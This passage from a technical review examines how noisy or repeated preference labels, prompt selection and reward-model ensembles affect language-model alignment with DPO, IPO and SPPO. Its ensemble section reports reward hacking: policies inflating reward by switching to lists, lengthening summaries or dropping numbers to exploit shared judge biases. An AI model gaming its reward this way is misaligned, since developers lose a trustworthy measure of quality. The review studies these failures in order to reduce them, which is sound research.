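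VRPO's third remedy corresponds to comparing two responses against the same opponents before subtracting their win rates. For A and B in the five-response example, this reduces the variance of the difference by 91% with soft labels. With one hard label per opponent, the reduction is only 7%, because each response's verdicts have separate noise, which subtraction doesn't cancel.

Reward models also benefit from pooling over opponents. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with a general preference estimator, given the same number of annotations on $K$ responses. If Bradley-Terry scores describe the judge, the reward model can combine all $K-1$ comparisons that involve a response. The general preference estimator can use only the repeats on each pair, and its error bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt K$. A win rate against the policy pools comparisons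 without assuming scores, but it doesn't measure how the response does against a particular opponent.

### More prompts or more verdicts per pair?

Each repeated verdict could have gone to another prompt instead. If the loss is linear in its label, as in IPO, and prompts are free, repeating is a bad trade. With $B$ verdicts in total and $m$ on each pair, the variance of the average gradient is

$$\frac{m\,V_{\text{pair}} + V_{\text{verdict}}}{B}$$

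where $V_{\text{pair}}$ is the variance between pairs under exact preference probabilities and $V_{\text{verdict}}$ is what one hard label adds. In the five-response example these are 1.2 and 6.3, relative to a variance of 1 for exact win rates. Three verdicts per pair would raise the variance of the gradient by 32% and five by 64%. Differences between prompts, which the example leaves out, would make repeats look worse still.

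The formula describes a single step on fresh data, whereas a network that sees its data several times may memorise bad labels. The best experiments on this come from image classification. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) fixed the number of annotations and varied how many went to each image. The ImageNet experiments used 1.2 million simulated labels, with either one label per image or up to nine per image on correspondingly fewer images. One label per image gave the lowest error, as it did with 35,000 real annotations from the MS-COCO dataset.

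However, their training method makes single labels more useful. It estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions, then weights the labels accordingly. Their theory favours labelling each item once if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. With an older method that infers reliability only from agreement between workers, results improved as labels per image rose from one to five. In that test, a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest guessed.

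Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, also found that repeated labels can help. They studied poker hands and images of handwritten digits with controlled amounts of label noise. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel old examples rather than add new ones.

These results apply only partly to preferences. An image of a cat has one right label, and a worker who writes "dog" has made a mistake. If a judge prefers a response with probability 0.6, the 40% of verdicts against it are correct samples of that preference, and IPO needs them. A majority vote of three would exaggerate the preference by raising the share of labels for the favourite from 60% to 65%. A developer who repeats comparisons for IPO should therefore average the verdicts instead of voting. Repeats make more sense if the aim is only to identify the better response, but a wrong choice matters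 little when the two responses are close.

More pairs help only if their labels are good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data for its reward models brought almost no gain. With 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Curation corrects consistent mistakes as well as random ones, so the result doesn't show that repeating the original comparisons would have helped.

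Cheap labels can be the better purchase on a small budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and labels from a weak model at $0.10, then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on various mixtures. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. Between these budgets, a mixture could work best.

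### When are repeats necessary?

Measuring how noisy a judge is requires repeating some comparisons, but a small sample is enough. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when it sees the same pair again, running 400 pairs twice measures that rate to within about one percentage point. The rest of the budget can go to judging pairs once each.

Without repeated calls, chance variation is easy to mistake for an effect of wording or order. Feng, Meng and colleagues collected over a million verdicts from six judges to separate the three. In one check, they gave the judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt and order, the usual estimate of this effect was 0.041, because chance made the prompts look different. Counting agreement only between separate calls removed this error and brought the estimate to −0.005. The correction also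 reversed the ranking of two judges by their sensitivity to wording.

Agreement between repeated calls can create false confidence. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the variation between identical calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised the variation between differently worded prompts from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature 0, rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the options is therefore more useful than repeating the same call.

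In tests on 120 new items, a vote of four calls was not reliably better than a single call. The four calls used two wordings, each in both orders. Averaged over eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule, always using one call was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than always voting. Order effects often split the votes 2–2, and one of the two tie rules counted a split as no answer.

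Human disagreement is another reason to collect repeats. The MultiPref dataset has four annotations for each of 10,461 comparisons, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes training on one randomly drawn annotation per comparison and testing against the majority, which is a sensible way to use them. Repeats are more valuable in a test set than in a training set, because the test set is small and is used to draw conclusions about particular models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that when raters differ, collecting more responses per item is an efficient way to reach statistical significance.

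Pairs need not all get the same number of repeats. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) sends the next query to the pair whose variance divided by its number of queries so far is largest. Under this rule, a pair with a preference probability of 0.5 would receive about five times as many verdicts as one at 0.95. The rule minimises the largest error on any pair, which suits choosing a winner or building a leaderboard, but it isn't designed to make an average gradient accurate. Methods that select the best-scoring response also need fresh verdicts on it to avoid selection bias.

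### Which prompts deserve comparisons?

Some prompts produce responses so similar that comparing them teaches the model little. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose to find these before paying for labels. Their measure, preference variance or PVar, is the variance of the preference probability over random pairs of responses to one prompt. The average is always 1/2, because each pair counts in both orders, so

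$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the preference probabilities across pairs of responses is 0 if the judge is indifferent between all responses and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a near-certain winner. Guo and colleagues estimate this variance by generating five responses, scoring them with a reward model, and computing the probabilities from the differences in score.

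One theorem shows that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$, where PVar is computed from the preference probabilities implied by the policy's own log-ratios. These probabilities are all 1/2 when DPO starts, so the bound would be zero, even though a judge with clear preferences still produces updates. A second theorem uses the reward model's probabilities instead, but adds an error term that can easily exceed 0.25 early in training.

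A simpler argument supports the idea. At the start of DPO, a pair's average update is proportional to the judge's preference probability minus 1/2. The average update for a prompt is therefore at most proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$, so a low PVar guarantees a small average update. A prompt with a high PVar may still not produce a useful update.

Guo and colleagues trained two models on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

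| Model | Prompts from | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points here and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard. The lowest half also beat the random half in two of the four cases on Arena-Hard, so the ordering is less consistent than it appears in the table.

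Small gradients probably don't explain these gains. Guo and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt with hard labels, so even a tiny score difference on a low-PVar prompt produced a full-strength update. Choosing high-PVar prompts removes many labels based on tiny differences, and soft labels might achieve some of the same benefit without discarding prompts.

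PVar also did better than selecting prompts by the largest gap between any two rewards. Across two further datasets and reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it led by 0.4 to 2.1 points in length-controlled win rate. The gap depends on only two of the five responses, so one odd score affects it more. But PVar is also noisy. It is 0.048 in the five-response example, and would fall to 0.018 if a near-copy of A replaced the weak response E.

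Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on existing labels for the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all the data. They don't report a run on a random 10%, so the gain could come partly from training on less data. They also call the labels human annotations, but *D2PO* (2024) describes UltraFeedback as annotated by GPT-4. Selecting the prompts requires five responses and their reward scores for every prompt, so it saves money only if the final labels are much more expensive than generating and scoring those responses.

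*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with small predicted reward margins, which looks like the opposite of the previous rule. The two rules are compatible if the prediction comes from the model being trained, because DPO's average update is large when the judge clearly prefers one response and the model's own margin is still small. In the paper's experiments, using more of the annotation budget in early rounds worked better.

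Which model wrote the responses also matters. In *D2PO*'s experiments, methods that collected labels on the current policy's responses did much better than methods with a fixed set of comparisons, even when the fixed set was much larger. *D2PO* also trains a separate model on the new labels and uses it to judge further responses. On a simple word-collecting task, this approach reached the same reward with 100 labels as training directly on the labels did with 300.

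## What do ensembles show about errors that more comparisons cannot remove?

More comparisons by the same judge do not reduce judge error, so a developer who wants to reduce it has to consult different judges. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from *ensembles*, groups of reward models that researchers combined to limit over-optimisation.

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. Some developers also give each member a different random resample of the data. They use the variance of the members' scores to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring reward models' uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant method.

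The scores of an ensemble's members agree where the data determine the answer and spread out where each model has to extrapolate. The spread therefore reflects error from the random seed and, less directly, from having too little training data. It doesn't measure how divided people are, because it is zero if every member has learned that 60% of people prefer one response to another. It is also zero if every member has learned the same mistake, such as overrating long answers.

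### Individual and shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. Write judge $j$'s error on a response as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all judges and $u_j$ is that judge's own independent error. For the average of $J$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

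Adding judges reduces only the individual part of the error. The formula for the spread does not contain $c$, so judges can agree closely and still be far from the truth.

Suppose people would prefer a certain list-style answer to 60% of what the policy writes. The available judges all overrate lists, and on average they prefer this answer to 70% of the policy's output. The answer's win rate varies across judges with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each verdict is a hard label that compares the answer with a new output from the policy.

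| Judges | Opponents per judge | Sampling noise | Individual judge error | Shared bias | Total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 100 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding opponents removes the sampling noise and adding judges removes their individual errors, but the total error never falls below 0.10. On SPPO's scale, the answer's training target should be 100, but the best estimate in the table puts it near 200. With five judges and 100 opponents each, the five win rates would scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and nobody could tell from them that people would put the win rate at 0.60.

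With only five verdicts, sampling noise is the largest error on any one prompt, but it mostly averages out over many prompts. The bias favours lists every time, so it doesn't average out, and the policy learns it.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a setting where they could measure true quality. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, learned from these labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data.

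They combined the members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_J$ in three ways:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_j r_j, \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2$$

If a response has a true score of 0 and one of five ensemble members overrates it by 5 points while the others are right, the mean is 1, the worst case is 0 and the variance-penalised score is −1 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules, which are the conservative ones, therefore give the policy no incentive to produce this response. If all five members instead overrate it by 1 point, all three rules give a score of 1.

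The first test was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Coste and colleagues used values of $n$ up to 12,500. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by around 30% without label noise and around 75% with it. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean did over-optimise when labels were noisy.

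In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse because it could not move far enough from its starting point. The conservative rules lower the reward where the members disagree, while the KL penalty also limits drift towards responses that every member overrates.

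Disagreement between the ensemble members explains much of the result. With noisy labels, the variance between members started much higher. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. The policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that some members overrated. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

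This experiment mostly tested errors that more data could have removed. Random flips favour no particular kind of response, and each label is still right 75% of the time, so enough labels would recover the gold model's ranking. Real annotators also have consistent preferences for things like length or formatting, which random flips do not imitate.

### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* contains five models from different pretraining runs, while a *fine-tune ensemble* contains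 five from the same run.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, judged 71.4% of summary comparisons correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on the responses that optimisation selects. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63 on average, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. Judged by the scores from other runs, about a quarter of the apparent gain over a random summary came from the first model's own errors. Scores from the same run alone would have shown less than half of that error.

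The next table gives win rates against the policy's ordinary output for best-of-$n$ sampling with the largest reward models. An even larger reward model, T5-XXL, determines which output wins.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
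| Pretrain ensemble, worst case | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did better than the conservative rules here, except on summaries with the smallest reward models, where the conservative rules were slightly ahead. Coste and colleagues also used small models, as well as noisy labels, which may be why the conservative rules helped them more. Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, because only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards matter. All of a model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant, and the lowest score may then come from the model with the lowest constant. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the reward models' loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

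In reinforcement learning, a pretrain ensemble delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. The table shows average T5-XXL scores on the helpfulness task for the smallest reward models, where each ensemble averages its members' rewards.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
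| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, quality collapses first with the single model and then with the fine-tune ensemble. It also starts to fall with the pretrain ensemble.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and even a fine-tune ensemble has to keep several reward models in memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and uses the lowest of the three scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this reached about the same gold score as three separate models. The members share almost all their weights, so they probably share more errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adapters inside the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than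 members with only their own scoring layer.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. They found five changes in the policies' output that pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
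- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- These summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

The preference data contain no preference for lists, so the reward models apparently learned to favour them while generalising from other features. Models with different pretraining seeds generalised in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimated it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy far from that data, where every ensemble member can extrapolate in the same wrong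 direction.

Shared errors also affect evaluation. The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models under test. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they instead used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has since proved the general result. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models at random from some training procedure and trains the best possible policy on their mean score. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model, with a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal policy if the average model is right, but a policy with the same bias if the average model is biased.

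They also show why a weak KL penalty makes biases so harmful. The best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. A bias too small to matter in a single comparison can therefore dominate the trained policy.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

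A developer might hope that judges trained on different data make more independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

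The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\phi$, their average is about as accurate as that of

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. For nine judges this is 2.2, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

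The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average judge. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli concludes that larger panels cannot replace independent evaluation, but they have some value for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. In the first test, the vote beat the average judge by 4.5 points.

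Mixing model families has not stopped reward hacking in training either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned mathematics from the average verdict of four evaluators: itself and models from three other families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

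Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five judges. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in mathematics, and the judges chose one answer per problem. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems, far more than any of these methods did. The best single judge, chosen on separate data, found 9, the plain mean found 12, and three more elaborate rules, including the worst case, found 13 each. The differences between the rules are too small to mean much, but they are consistent with the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues that conservative rules improve little on the mean.

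The later work therefore supports the more cautious reading of 2023. Ensembles reliably remove some error. Coste and colleagues used them to nearly eliminate over-optimisation, but that result has not carried over to judges with shared biases. Methods that subtract an uncertainty estimate from the reward have strong theoretical guarantees, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that they are rarely practical for modern language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution instead of a single score. This could express uncertainty more directly, but the model would still learn any bias in its training data.

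*RewardUQ* finds that a reward model's size and starting point matter most for the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. It evaluates the estimates on preference data, not on policies trained with them. Starting every ensemble member from the same tuned model could improve the results on preference data but also cause the members to share more errors.

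### Training on reward scores instead of winners

A reward model can also help with the problem DPO has when each pair has a single label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is worse than infinite log-odds alone would suggest. Suppose every response appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the losers' probabilities approach zero, provided the winners keep some fixed positive probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

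Their remedy is to fit a reward model $r$ to the labels first and then train the policy to match its scores. With $u(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\left(u(y_1) - u(y_2) - \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The reward model's scores are finite, so the training target is finite too. For example, a reward gap of 1.39, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.8, gives a target of $1.39/\beta$ whichever response won the one recorded comparison. The reward model also reduces sampling noise by combining evidence from similar pairs, but its errors carry over to the policy.

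To limit these errors, Fisch and colleagues also train on an ensemble. They seek the policy that improves most on the reference policy when the improvement is measured by whichever member rates it lowest. Each member has its own optimal policy, and they prove that the solution is the one closest to the reference policy. In practice, each training step fits the policy to the member it already matches best and adds a penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy tends to produce.

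Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on Reddit summaries with a known length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled all the pairs and later scored the trained policies. The researchers then selected datasets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tends to score longer summaries higher, so the datasets in which shorter ones usually won were the hardest. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the methods that trained on reward scores beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

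The ensemble worked because its members did not share the same length bias. Fisch and colleagues trained the five members on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the full dataset favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a member trained on data that favoured long ones. Choosing these subsets required knowing about the length bias in advance. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no gain.

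The benefits were small on ordinary data. On a helpfulness dataset without an artificial bias, the ensemble's policy beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. Most of the gain over DPO came from training on scores, and the ensemble added 0.2 percentage points.

### Measuring a shared bias

A developer cannot learn the judges' shared bias from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human verdicts or an automatic check of the answer.

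Noise in the outside measure can look just like an error the judges share. If the measure scores a response too low by chance, every judge appears to overrate that response. Researchers can solve this by using two outside measures with independent errors, computing the judges' apparent errors against each measure separately, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The measures' own noise cancels on average in that covariance.

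There are few good outside measures of the qualities that pairwise judges are supposed to assess. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges from different model families out of the ensembles and compared their scores. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the two must have judged quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

Human verdicts are an alternative for open-ended prompts, and testing for a suspected bias requires relatively few of them. In the example with lists, a developer could ask one person for each of 600 prompts to compare a list-style answer with a random alternative. If people prefer the lists 60% of the time, the measured rate would have a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish it from the judges' 70%. One verdict per prompt is enough because the bias concerns list-style answers in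 general.

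## What happens to trained models when comparisons are fewer or labels noisier?

Training the same model with fewer comparisons directly tests how much their number matters. For SPPO, the only published test compares training with win rates estimated from two responses and from five. Most other experiments keep the number of comparisons fixed and deliberately flip labels, which produces a different kind of error from having few comparisons.

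### SPPO with two responses instead of five

Wu and colleagues ran their usual three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct with $K = 2$ and with $K = 5$. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results and average response lengths in characters.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate, K = 2 | K = 5 | Raw win rate, K = 2 | K = 5 | Length, K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% | 1,948 | 1,855 |
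| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% | 1,999 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% | 1,961 | 2,163 |

They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rates. They also note that responses lengthened less with $K = 2$. They list $K = 3$ as a third setting but give no results for it.

With only 805 prompts, the benchmark is too small to support a strong conclusion. A win rate near 28% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.2. The 95% interval for the true third-round advantage of $K = 5$ in length-controlled win rate therefore runs from about −4 to +5 points. The interval may be somewhat narrower because both models answered the same prompts, but chance differences between training runs would widen it. All three rounds of SPPO gained only 11.4 points in total, so $K = 2$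 could have lost a quarter of that gain without anyone noticing. The 2.8-point gap in the raw win rate is also within the margin of error, and the longer responses with $K = 5$ could explain it.

The main problem is that the two settings hardly differ in noise, which a larger benchmark would not have fixed. In both, the policy generated five responses per prompt, and PairRM's scores for all five determined which two to train on. One setting used fewer comparisons, but only to calculate the targets. PairRM's verdicts never contradict each other, so neither setting had any noise from inconsistency.

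The targets may have changed little. With $K = 2$, the self-tie halves an estimate's distance from 1/2, which on its own would shrink the targets. But the winner's only opponent is the worst of the five responses, which it is more likely to beat than a typical one. In the five-response example, A beats E with probability 0.90, so A's estimated win rate is $(0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70$. The targets are +200 for A and −200 for E, a gap of 400, compared with +150 and −230, a gap of 380, at $K = 5$.

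This near-match is no accident of the example. If Bradley-Terry holds and the rewards are close together, a preference probability is approximately $\frac12 + \frac14(r - r')$. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the rewards of the winner and the loser, the gap between their targets is then

$$\eta\big(\widehat P_w - \widehat P_l\big) \approx \frac{\eta}{4}\,(r_w - r_l)$$

for both values of $K$. The gaps differ when the judge is nearly certain about every pair. The targets are then ±250 at $K = 2$ and ±400 at $K = 5$. For closely matched responses, though, the two settings trained on the same pairs with nearly the same target gaps, so similar results were likely however sensitive SPPO is to noise. *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up method, keeps $K = 5$ and PairRM's choice of best and worst.

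In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sampled responses in a related method, Direct Nash Optimization. GPT-4o rated the policy's responses to each prompt alongside its own response. A DPO-style loss then used the pairs whose ratings differed enough. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by at most 2.1 points. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses, or accepting only pairs in which they won, lowered the win rate by between 6 and 10 points.

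In this method, drawing more samples adds candidates and possible pairs but leaves each rating as noisy as before. The result is therefore more about the number of training pairs than the accuracy of each estimate. It also comes from single runs.

*ArenaRL* tests the effect of fewer comparisons more directly, but mainly on rankings. It compares a full round robin, in which every response meets every other, with four other tournament designs. Ordinary knockouts did poorly because good responses could eliminate each other early. Seeding the draw, by first comparing each response with the policy's greedy response, brought accuracy close to that of the round robin. However, this accuracy measures agreement with a larger set of verdicts from the same judge.

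### Flipping labels on purpose

Experiments with corrupted labels can set the error rate exactly. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to write helpful dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. For each prompt, the starting model wrote eight responses, which Gao and colleagues grouped at random into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of error:

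- **Random:** every correct label flips with the same probability.
- **Stochastic:** the labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big((r(y) - r(y'))/\gamma\big)$, where $r$ is the gold reward. A larger $\gamma$ makes the verdicts less predictable.
- **Gaussian:** the labeller adds normally distributed noise to each gold reward and picks the response with the higher total.

For each kind, they tuned the settings to produce wrong labels at rates from 5% to 50%, in steps of 5 points. They ran each experiment 5 to 10 times and measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's.

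| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10 more points of wrong labels cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | 10 more points of wrong labels cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50%, so training helps |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training does harm |

The curve steepens because wrong labels shrink the average update but not the random error per pair. If a share $\varepsilon$ of correct labels flips at random, the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, and the average update shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its original size. The number of pairs needed for an equally reliable average therefore grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 3 times as many at 20% wrong labels, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

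Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *ROPO* with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, on three datasets. They flipped 20% or 40% of the existing labels, some of which were presumably already wrong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with reference answers. The next table summarises the losses in win rate, in percentage points, across the six combinations of model and dataset.

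| Method | Average loss, 20% flipped | Largest loss, 20% flipped | Average loss, 40% flipped | Largest loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| IPO | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| ROPO | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

IPO's smaller average losses fit the earlier argument that a few misleading verdicts can push DPO much further than IPO. But on Reddit summaries with Mistral, IPO lost more than DPO when 40% of the labels were wrong.

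DPO also got worse with repeated passes over data with flipped labels. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three, presumably because the model memorised wrong labels.

ROPO changes DPO in three ways. Its loss reduces the weight of a pair when the label strongly conflicts with the policy's ranking, where DPO would increase it. After a round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then samples new responses to the discarded prompts and treats both original responses as better than the new ones, which adds information that the flipping did not corrupt. On one dataset with Mistral, when 40% of labels were flipped, the new loss alone reduced the damage from 7.9 points to 2.9. The new responses added little there, but Liang and colleagues did not test their contribution on Reddit summaries, where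 ROPO beat DPO by at least 16 points even without added flips.

### Results on newer models

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 20,000 comparisons and three random seeds per setting. A reward model compared each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

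| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

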